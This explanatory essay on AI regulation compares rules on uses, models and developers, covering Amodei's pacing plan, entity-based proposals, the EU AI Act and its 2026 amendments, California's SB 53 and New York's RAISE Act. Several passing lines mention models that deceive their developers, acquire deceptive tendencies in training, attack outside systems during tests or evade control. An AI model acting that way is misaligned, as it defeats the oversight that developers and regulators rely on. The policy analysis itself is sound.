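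The two positions can be consistent. Anthropic might lose its place at the frontier by pausing, whereas it would lose some customers by refusing two uses but keep its research intact. A company may also decline to take part in something it thinks wrong even if others will do it anyway. But that reason would also support some unilateral pauses, so Anthropic needs to explain why it counts for more with surveillance than with a dangerous model. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

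### Google's changes in February 2025

Google made a similar pair of changes a year earlier. On 4 February 2025, it removed from its AI Principles a 2018 pledge not to pursue AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The same day, Google DeepMind published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which recommended security levels for dangerous models and added an approach for handling models that might deceive their developers.

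There is little evidence that Google exchanged a promise about use for promises about capability, although it presented the changes together. Google DeepMind had published its first framework in May 2024, so the framework and the pledge coexisted for almost nine months. The new version of the framework also did not replace the pledge, since none of its thresholds covered conventional weapons or surveillance.

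Google also kept its usage policy for customers in force. It dropped a pledge that limited its own business and would have been an obstacle to defence contracts. It explained the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. That would have been a reason to drop the pledge with or without a capability framework.

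## Should law target models, uses or developers?

Google could drop its pledge on weapons, and Anthropic could drop its promise to pause, because each company had written its own rule. A company can't repeal a law, so people who distrust voluntary rules want legislators to pass binding ones. Legislators then have to decide whether a law should apply based on how someone uses AI, the model's characteristics, or the kind of company that built it.

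In the virus example, a law on uses would punish the attacker. A law on models would require the developer to test and protect the strong model before release. A law on developers would apply to the company because of its size or spending and could regulate its security and staff as well as its models.

### The case for regulating uses

Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, argues for use rules on behalf of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and so has money at stake. Jeremy Howard, a researcher who helped develop the training method behind today's language models, reaches much the same conclusion from how the technology works. Together with an argument from American speech law, their case runs as follows:

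1. A model harms nobody until someone puts it to use.
2. The maker of a general tool can't ensure that nobody uses it harmfully.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication, and the First Amendment may protect publishing them.
4. Legislators should therefore restrict harmful uses and leave the building and publishing of models alone.

Howard (2024), in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, defends the claim that harm begins with use by separating release from deployment. Release means giving other people the weights and code, and deployment means running them in a system that affects something. Howard would regulate only deployment, because weights do nothing until someone runs them. He includes deployment inside the developer's own company, so his rule could cover a model that attacks outside systems during a test, even though no customer is involved.

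Perault compares models to general tools such as hammers. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but it has no separate rules for making hammers. He adds that American legislators did not regulate the basic protocols of the internet and instead held people responsible for what they built with them. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), makes a similar comparison with web browsers and calculators.

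Howard also gives evidence that a developer can't control what a published model becomes. Qwen 2, a Chinese model, repeated the Chinese government's positions on Taiwan and the detention camps in Xinjiang. Someone retrained it for about 0.03% of its original training time, and the new version contradicted those positions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have kept the original developer responsible for such a version. The bill's sponsor had said that this responsibility would end only if the retraining took more than 25% of the original computation.

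The hammer comparison leaves out products that regulators check before sale, such as medicines. Perault could answer that a medicine has a few approved purposes, while a model, like a computer, has many uses. But that generality also makes uses hard to regulate. According to openparliament.ca, Jeremie Harris told Canadian legislators that nobody can count all the applications of a system like ChatGPT. He called regulating applications one at a time a "losing game of whac-a-mole" for the more extreme risks.

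A bigger problem with rules on use is that a trial comes after the harm, which is too late if the harm is an epidemic. Howard's earlier essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), argues that nobody will truly understand the effects of advanced AI until someone creates it, so a hasty law could be worse than the problem. That uncertainty is a good reason to keep a law's details easy to change, but it doesn't do much to justify waiting when the harm would be permanent.

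The free-speech objection to regulating models may also apply to some rules about use. An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to count as pure speech, though it calls the point contestable. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. But Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, thinks that two kinds of use rule would fail the same test: bans on AI companions for minors and sweeping bans on expert advice from AI. Speech law therefore gives legislators a reason to write narrow rules of any kind, but only a limited reason to prefer use rules.

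### Do use rules mean watching everyone?

In May 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a government can enforce use rules only by checking what everyone does with AI. He predicted detailed interventions, endless paperwork and, eventually, universal surveillance. He argued that if the rules covered the technology instead, the developer could deal with them and everyone else would be free.

Dean Ball replied in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* that Mowshowitz had confused rules on use, which single out an application of AI, with rules on conduct, which forbid an act such as fraud whatever tool a person uses. Ball's example was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could guess how someone felt from a phone's camera feed. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that do this in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Ball pointed out that a person may lawfully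 guess a colleague's mood from their face, and he saw no obvious reason to forbid a chatbot to do the same.

Ball is right that a ban on fraud needs no general surveillance, because the police can start from a victim's complaint. But that works only when there is a victim who notices. His emotion example also ignores scale. A teacher glances at a few faces in a lesson. A camera that reads 30 pupils once a second, for five hours a day and 180 days a year, makes about 97 million readings:

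30 × 18,000 × 180 = 97,200,000

A society might reasonably forbid the readings while still accepting the glances. Ball's approach leaves some room for this, since he would update the law where AI makes new crimes possible, but each update would look a lot like a use rule.

The economist Samuel Hammond, whose remarks had started the exchange, answered that Ball had proved his point by showing how broad the European rules were. Hammond agreed that conduct rules would be better, but said they had little to do with whether the government should use computing thresholds to select the leading laboratories for oversight. He later added on Hyperdimensional that he opposed statutory rules for frontier models and wanted only oversight of the companies under national security powers. By then, the two disagreed mostly about whom the government should watch.

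### The case for regulating models

People who want rules on models start from the harms that use rules handle worst:

1. Some harms are so large that no penalty afterwards could repair or reliably deter them.
2. A government can supervise one developer more easily than millions of users.
3. Some dangers arise in training or internal testing, before any customer has the model.
4. The government should therefore require checks on dangerous models before release, and sometimes before training.

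Some invented figures show why penalties may deter too little. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so it bears only a tenth of the expected harm:

- Expected harm to everyone: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion
- Expected loss to the company: 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

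The most prominent current proposal of this kind comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that he wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a broader law with five principles.

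The plan would apply to a model from the start of training. The developer would assess the risks when training began and again when staff started to use the model, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the model. Outside evaluators with roughly an employee's access would check that the developer's safety practices worked as described. If the model was significantly more capable, the developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. The government could block a model's release, internal training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

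The remaining principle concerns the pace of development. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Amodei had considered capping the computation companies use for capabilities research, but now prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without safety and security to match. This rewards a company for making its models safer, whereas a cap only slows it down. Parekh describes the combined result as close to "a license to train".

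Amodei does not want these rules to replace existing law. As quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they complied with the new rules. He also wants a federal law to be mainly a floor that states could exceed in most areas. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would have given states less room, letting them regulate only issues outside the safety functions that a federal law covered.

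David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to benefit itself. He objected that a large laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the plan's fixed costs, but companies that build many small custom models can't (post quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

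Suppose assessments and tests cost $5 million per model. A laboratory with one model and $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of its revenue on them. A software company with 40 custom models and $100 million in revenue would have to spend $200 million, twice its revenue. This would be a decisive objection to a law covering every model, but Amodei's principles refer to frontier models and frontier companies. The software company would therefore pay nothing unless legislators defined "frontier" badly or widened the definition later.

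VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones people can download and customise. This counts against Sacks's wish to exempt small models, but it doesn't help Amodei much, because if the law has to cover small models to be safe, it will impose the costs Sacks describes.

The suspicion about motives has some basis. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had acknowledged in his essay that calls for regulation get the company accused of regulatory capture. A waiting period would slow Anthropic while it leads, but it would also slow a rival about to overtake it. Karpf's main question was whether the industry should be allowed to regulate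 itself, and the November plan partly addresses this by giving the decision to Congress and an agency. Motives can be questioned on both sides, since Andreessen Horowitz would gain from lighter rules on its startups.

A more practical objection is that no test before release can cover every tool a model will later use or every setting it will operate in. An article in Fortune (2026) makes this point and proposes continuous real-world evaluation instead of a single certificate. Amodei's embedded evaluators would catch some problems that appear later inside the company, but they would see much less of what a hospital or bank does with the model.

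Others think the plan is too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that would rather pause AI research and negotiate with China. The group's model, which it calls highly uncertain, predicts that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months.

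The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. If the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland's group would expect delays of about two and four weeks. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by six weeks, but research continued in the meantime, and the group estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

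Lifland would cap the computation used for AI research instead of relying on capability thresholds. One advantage of a cap is that an agency could measure computation without deciding whether a model was dangerous, while thresholds require uncertain tests and judgements that companies already struggle with. But a cap also restricts research that makes models safer, unless the agency can distinguish it from other research. Lifland still supports giving the government power to block a model. He expects the decisions to be contested, but thinks companies would weigh the public's interest less accurately than a government would.

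### The case for regulating developers

A third approach is entity-based regulation, which applies to a company because of the company's own features, such as its research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue for it with these premises:

1. Use rules burden a huge number of people and miss dangers that arise in training.
2. Model rules depend on technical features that soon stop tracking danger.
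3. Many of the worst risks come from how a company operates as a whole, and leading companies change more slowly than their models.
4. A law on frontier AI should therefore apply to large developers.

Ball's view of use rules had moved closer to that of his old opponents. He and Ramakrishnan criticise HB 1709, a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. They add that a user can rarely detect a deceptive tendency that a model acquired in training, and may be the one deceived.

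Their main example of a model rule is SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which worked through a problem at length before answering, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Counting the operations is also hard. If a training run fails and the company restarts it halfway, a regulator has to decide whether to count the lost work.

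A legal trigger based on dangerous abilities would avoid this arithmetic, but it would create a worse problem. If the law applied to a company only after someone found a dangerous ability, the company would have a reason not to look. This is a strong objection to using the companies' capability thresholds to decide whom the law covers. It is weaker against Amodei's plan, which would make outsiders do some of the looking.

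Some risks also have little to do with any particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention a company that lets a foreign government steal a secret training method, and one that fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. They compare AI developers to banks, where a process failure can make a safe product risky overnight. Medicines, by contrast, rarely change after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to regulate each one separately.

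As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research towards broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company that spent $900 million last year and plans to spend $1.1 billion this year would be covered, but a startup that spends $40 million adapting someone else's model would not, however capable that model is. They count only five to ten American companies at the frontier, so a small regulator could concentrate on those.

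Under the entity-based approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and again before any decision likely to increase them substantially. The law would then not need to define a "new" model. A company may adjust the same model dozens of times a year, and a rule requiring a report on each new model would have to specify which adjustments counted.

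A company might try to stay below the spending limit by splitting itself up. It could, for example, divide $2.4 billion of research among three subsidiaries that each spend $800 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few developers the trick would be obvious.

Laws triggered by a developer's spending work less well against dangerous abilities that spread to smaller companies. Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to develop today and the cost halves every year. In three years it would cost $125 million, so a developer could reach it while spending far less than the trigger. The law would still cover the leading companies, but they might no longer be the main source of that danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the newest models will always bring risks of their own, so the law would still be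 necessary. They admit that they "do not have any very good answer" for everything behind the frontier, beyond investing heavily in making infrastructure harder to attack.

Their proposal also leaves open what covered companies must do, so a legislator who accepted their whole argument would still have to write most of the law. The duties could be as light as publishing information or as heavy as the constant inspection of a nuclear plant, and the two authors may disagree about which is right.

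### Where the positions really conflict

Applied to the same four cases, the three kinds of law leave different gaps.

| Case | Law on uses | Law on models | Law on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A bank's simple model refuses loans unfairly** | Covers the bank | Misses it, because the model is weak | Misses it, because the bank is not a frontier developer |
| **An attacker uses a strong model to alter a virus** | Punishes the attacker afterwards | Requires safeguards before release | Requires safeguards if the developer is large enough |
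| **A spy steals a training method** | Punishes the spy for theft | Misses it, because the secret is not a model | Can require better security |
| **A small company publishes a dangerous model** | Does nothing until someone runs the model | Covers it if the model meets the trigger | Misses it |

A country could have all three kinds of law, and most supporters of each kind allow for the others. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to put less emphasis on rules for uses and models but would not abolish them, and their proposal excludes narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on open-weight models, suggests that developers should answer for training and release, companies that build products should answer for the permissions they give a model, and users should answer for deliberate misuse.

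A single law can also combine the approaches, because whom it covers is separate from what it requires. A law might cover companies that spend over $1 billion on research, require stronger safeguards once one of a company's models crosses a capability threshold, and forbid the company to use that model for AI research for 60 days. The 60-day ban is Amodei's waiting period, a use restriction on the developer. A company couldn't avoid coverage by failing to test its models. It would still have some reason to avoid finding a dangerous ability, since the finding would bring extra duties, so outside testing would remain important.

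That combination seems better than any of the three alone for catastrophic risks, with conduct and use rules covering the bank and the fraudster. It would not satisfy Perault, who opposes any requirements on model development. A high spending limit largely addresses his concern about startups. His argument that existing law already punishes wrongdoers doesn't address harm that is too large to compensate or that nobody intended.

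Compromise is harder on publishing weights. Howard wants no law on release, but a regulator with the power to block dangerous models would sometimes have to stop a release. More than 230 companies and organisations have signed a letter defending open weights, according to *Responsibility follows control*. Their case is strongest where someone else will soon publish an equally capable model, so blocking a release would achieve little.

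How much a block achieves therefore depends on how long it lasts and what people can do in that time. If an American regulator had stopped a company from publishing the weights of a model like Mythos 5 in June, it might have gained five months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which hacks about as well, became public. Software companies could have fixed many flaws in that time. Five months would help much less against a model that could design a new virus, unless governments already had a vaccine they could adapt and the factories to make it.

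## Laws that combine capability thresholds and use restrictions

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026, covers both models and uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) summarizes the law as regulating AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A system here is a product people can use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and a model is the trained network inside it. The European Commission, which enforces part of the law, proposed the risk categories for systems in 2021. Parliament and the member states added the chapter on models during negotiations.

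### Banned and high-risk uses

According to the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, inferring people's emotions in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build a recognition database. These bans resemble the prohibitions in a usage policy, but they apply even if nobody has accepted a contract, and they cover both weak and strong models.

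The Act conditionally permits a longer list of high-risk uses, including scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and sorting CVs. The main duties fall on the provider, which develops the system and sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system in its work, has lighter duties.

A system's risk status depends on its intended purpose, which regulators take from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system can avoid high-risk status if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence a decision. The law firm DLA Piper's analysis, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), gives detecting duplicate documents and planning interviews as examples. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

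The same model can therefore be high-risk in one use and not in another. The Commission's draft guidance counts a mortgage as an essential service but not a premium credit card, so a bank might have to meet all the high-risk duties when it scores mortgage applicants and none of them when it scores premium cardholders.

The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon. It places no deployer duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal reasons.

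### Models with systemic risk

The rules on models start from capability. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, so it can rise as the leading models improve, and an older model can fall below it without becoming any safer. By contrast, the thresholds in company frameworks are mostly fixed and describe how much a model could help someone cause a particular harm.

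General capability is hard to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has crossed the line once its training has used more than 10²⁵ mathematical operations. Engineers estimate this number with a rule of thumb of about six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is:

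6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵

This model is just over the European threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the developer could still contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can change the threshold. These powers largely address the complaint that compute thresholds miss small but capable models, if the Commission notices such a model in time.

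The developer of a systemic-risk model must test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act does not explain in detail how to do this, so the Commission relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and companies may sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

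That chapter requires each signatory to write a Safety and Security Framework, much like the frameworks that companies had already published voluntarily. The signatory has to:

1. identify the systemic risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation
2. define risk tiers based on what a model can do
3. test the model and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable
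4. add safeguards, or hold the model back, if it is not
5. report the results to the Commission's AI Office before release

The law's general trigger thus determines which developers need to set specific thresholds. Those developers still have a good deal of discretion, because each decides where its own tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable.

The Code is more specific about who must do what inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities a signatory must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The signatory must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements are relevant to the criticism that Google DeepMind's framework doesn't make clear who may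 block a release.

Signing the Code does not prove compliance. Only official technical standards create a legal presumption that a company has met its duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers that violate the Act up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million.

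### How usage policies enter the law

The Act requires model developers to disclose their usage policies. According to Prighter's *Annex XI*, a copy of that part of the Act, the technical documentation that a developer must keep for regulators has to include "the acceptable use policies applicable". The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the developer to give the same policies to companies that build on its model. Neither annex specifies what a policy must forbid.

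The usage policy could have a larger effect on who counts as the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) addressed general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. The Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of such a product's intended purpose, making the product itself high-risk, if its usage policy, contract or advertising presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently exclude those uses.

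A disclaimer alone would not prevent this. If a company's terms forbid using its product for hiring decisions but its website shows a recruiter ranking candidates with it, the Commission would rely on the website. DLA Piper expects this standard to be hard to meet, because many developers advertise their products for recruitment and similar work. The guidelines are only a draft, and even the final version would not bind the courts.

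Anthropic's policy permits hiring decisions if there is qualified review and disclosure, rather than excluding them. Read literally, the draft could therefore make Anthropic's general assistant a high-risk system, while a rival that banned hiring decisions in all its materials would avoid that classification. If the rival rarely enforced its ban, the ban might protect applicants less than Anthropic's conditions do.

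The Commission could reply that developers who want the business should accept the duties that come with it. That seems fair for a product with a recruitment feature, but it is harder to defend for a general assistant whose maker has only tried to write sensible rules for what customers will do anyway.

### Example: a hiring tool built on a frontier model

Suppose a software company, the toolmaker, pays for access to a frontier model and builds a program that scores CVs from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain buys the program, receives 1,000 applications and has its recruiters read only the 50 highest-scoring ones.

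The program is high-risk because it evaluates individuals and its scores determine which applications anyone reads. The toolmaker could not avoid this classification by splitting the program into a parser, a scorer and a sorter, since regulators would assess their combined effect, as DLA Piper notes. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidance, a tool for finding discriminatory wording in a job advertisement would not be high-risk. A tool that writes a job description from a human's list of requirements could be exempt, but one that decides the requirements would be high-risk.

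Three companies have duties, and they begin at different times.

| | Owes already | Will owe from 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **Model developer** | Documentation for regulators and the toolmaker, including the usage policy; a copyright policy; a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk: tests, safeguards, incident reports and security | A written agreement with the toolmaker on the information, technical access and other help it will provide |
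| **Toolmaker** | Must tell applicants they are dealing with AI if the program chats with them; must not infer their emotions | Risk management, checks for bias in data, documentation, logs, a design that lets people oversee the program, accuracy and security, a conformity assessment, and registration |
| **Supermarket chain** | Must not use banned features, such as emotion recognition in interviews | Following the instructions, oversight by competent staff, monitoring, keeping logs, and telling workers and applicants |

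The toolmaker has the most to do, which makes sense because it chose the purpose and designed the scoring. Adapting the underlying model would not by itself make the toolmaker that model's provider too. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the Commission's guidance sets the threshold for this at roughly a third of the computation used to train the original. Training the 200-billion-parameter model once on a million CVs of 1,000 tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.01% of the original amount.

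Neither of Anthropic's two conditions requires anyone to compare groups, and the check for bias fills that gap. The toolmaker can make the comparison, and the amended Act allows it to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to do so. No other data must be adequate for the task, and the toolmaker must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

Suppose instead that there is no toolmaker, and the supermarket buys a general assistant that its own staff instruct to rank applicants. If the assistant was not already high-risk, the supermarket has changed the assistant's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under the amended rule, as given in the European Commission's *Article 25*. It then has the toolmaker's duties as well as its own.

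The assistant's developer stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system fails, and give the supermarket access for testing. These duties don't apply if the developer has "clearly specified" that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. The supermarket's right to this information can therefore depend on a sentence in a usage policy. Without the information, a supermarket could hardly complete a conformity assessment, so the exclusion gives it a strong practical reason not to use the assistant this way.

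The exclusion may protect the developer less than it seems to. A separate paragraph requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with an AI system or model. That paragraph exempts some free and open-source components, but not a supplier that has forbidden high-risk use. The supermarket would need an agreement to support a use that its existing contract prohibits, and the developer would presumably close the account instead of signing one.

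### What the 2026 amendments changed

The duties in the right-hand column of the table were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards companies were supposed to follow. The first of these standards appeared only in October 2026.

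The delay may last longer for some products. Mayer Brown explains that if a system is already in service before the new dates, the high-risk rules will generally apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A toolmaker that launches in November 2027 could in principle sell the same program for years without meeting those rules. But it will probably want to replace the underlying model every few months, and regulators may have to decide whether a new model is a significant change in design.

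The same law added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the ban covers a provider if the system is meant to produce this material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and its design, training or capabilities make such results foreseeable and easy to reproduce.

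In the second situation, a single rule combines both kinds of restriction. It forbids a use, but the provider's liability depends on what the system can do and how well the provider has safeguarded it. Frontier frameworks avoid rules this broad, but the EU required safeguards on all image generators capable of the forbidden use.

The rule could be severe for open-weight image models. The Act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned practices, and a provider can't excuse a dangerous system by citing a filter that users can easily remove. Removing the filter from early versions of Stable Diffusion, for example, would hardly count as the "significant technical modification" the text mentions.

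The ban on using such a system is narrower because it applies to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. The ban probably wouldn't cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, though national criminal law may apply. The prohibition as a whole therefore depends mostly on stopping the companies that supply the tools.

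That had barely begun when the ban took effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten leading sites were still online that afternoon. Only a site governed by Estonian law appeared to be down. The ten had drawn over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than 6 million of them from the EU. The Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of such tools. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but in October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) had already noted criticism that the Commission was enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources.

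The amendments leave the nine bans on uses of AI in force, along with the duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes. Since 2 December, providers of older generative systems have also had to mark their output in a machine-readable form, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The amendments did not postpone the main duties on model developers, although developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

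So the EU currently regulates the most capable models and the uses it considers unacceptable, but its rules for AI in lending, exams and hiring do not apply yet. Equality and data protection law still apply to those decisions, but Anthropic's contract currently sets stricter AI-specific conditions than the AI Act does for a customer that uses Claude to rank applicants.

### California and New York

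California and New York focus on large developers and catastrophic harm. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold is ten times the EU's, so the example model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under California's law. New York's RAISE Act became law that December, and amendments then made it similar to SB 53.

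| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | More than 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties also require annual revenue above $500 million | The same computation and revenue figures |
| **Catastrophic harm** | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | The same figures; the legislature's original bill had 100 people |
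| **Framework** | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Much the same |
| **Incident reports** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| **Status** | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under SB 53, a developer's framework must describe its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its security for unreleased models and its use of outside assessors, and must cover risks from using a model inside the company. The company chooses its own thresholds without needing state approval, but it must publish the framework, explain any significant change within 30 days and follow it.

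New York's original bill would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments dropped that prohibition and, in return, provided for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

The revenue test is a form of entity-based regulation, but it measures sales instead of research spending. A well-funded laboratory could spend $2 billion on training and still avoid the most extensive duties because it has no product to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposed test, based on research spending, would cover that laboratory.

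California's definition of catastrophic risk also covers only harm caused in certain ways. The harm must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition might therefore exclude an attack in which a criminal closely directed a model to shut down hospitals, however many people died. It would also exclude a campaign to manipulate an election, whereas the EU's Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

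SB 53 addresses usage policies much as the EU does. Developers releasing a new frontier model must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The law also requires large developers to follow their frameworks, but failing to enforce a usage policy breaks the law only if the developer's framework relies on that enforcement, as it well might for biological weapons.

The fines are small for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, since a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that. The threat of a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general may matter more.

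### Why Anthropic has two frameworks

Anthropic complies with SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. When it published the framework in December 2025, Anthropic said the voluntary policy would continue to set out what it considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

The separation also has legal advantages, because it lets Anthropic be more ambitious in its Responsible Scaling Policy than in its official California framework. If the policy were that framework, failing to carry out an ambitious plan in it could be a violation, which would give the company a reason to promise less. Anthropic also revises the policy often, and the statute would require a public justification for each significant change.

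Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the compliance framework makes the policy's promises harder to enforce, because California may not hold Anthropic to them, however strong they are. But the framework also goes further than the policy in one respect, since only the framework sorts models by hacking risk. The law seems to have led Anthropic to treat hacking more formally than it had chosen to on its own.

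OpenAI's two frameworks differ in the same way on harmful manipulation, which only the one written for regulators covers.

### State laws on particular uses

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would help an applicant whom the CV program treated unfairly, so Americans depend on other laws for that protection. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups and has required them to give notice when they use AI in hiring and similar decisions. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

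The auditor in New York City compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Suppose the CV program shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women:

- Selection rate for men: 300 ÷ 1,000 = 30%
- Selection rate for women: 210 ÷ 1,000 = 21%
- Impact ratio: 21 ÷ 30 = 0.7

The employer has to publish a summary of the results, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could report a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the tool, at some risk of a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law. The audit can still reveal a pattern of bias, whether the model behind the tool is strong or weak.

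Other states regulate different uses. California regulates companion chatbots, with particular protections for minors. Texas bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or unlawfully discriminate. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk decisions in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. A company that sells the CV program nationwide may therefore face several different rules on use, while the developer of its model must follow two similar laws on catastrophic risk.

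### Federal preemption

Congress could override, or preempt, state laws with a federal one. Developers and investors complain about the cost of complying with many different state rules, and President Trump has taken their side. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to attach conditions to some federal funding and to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

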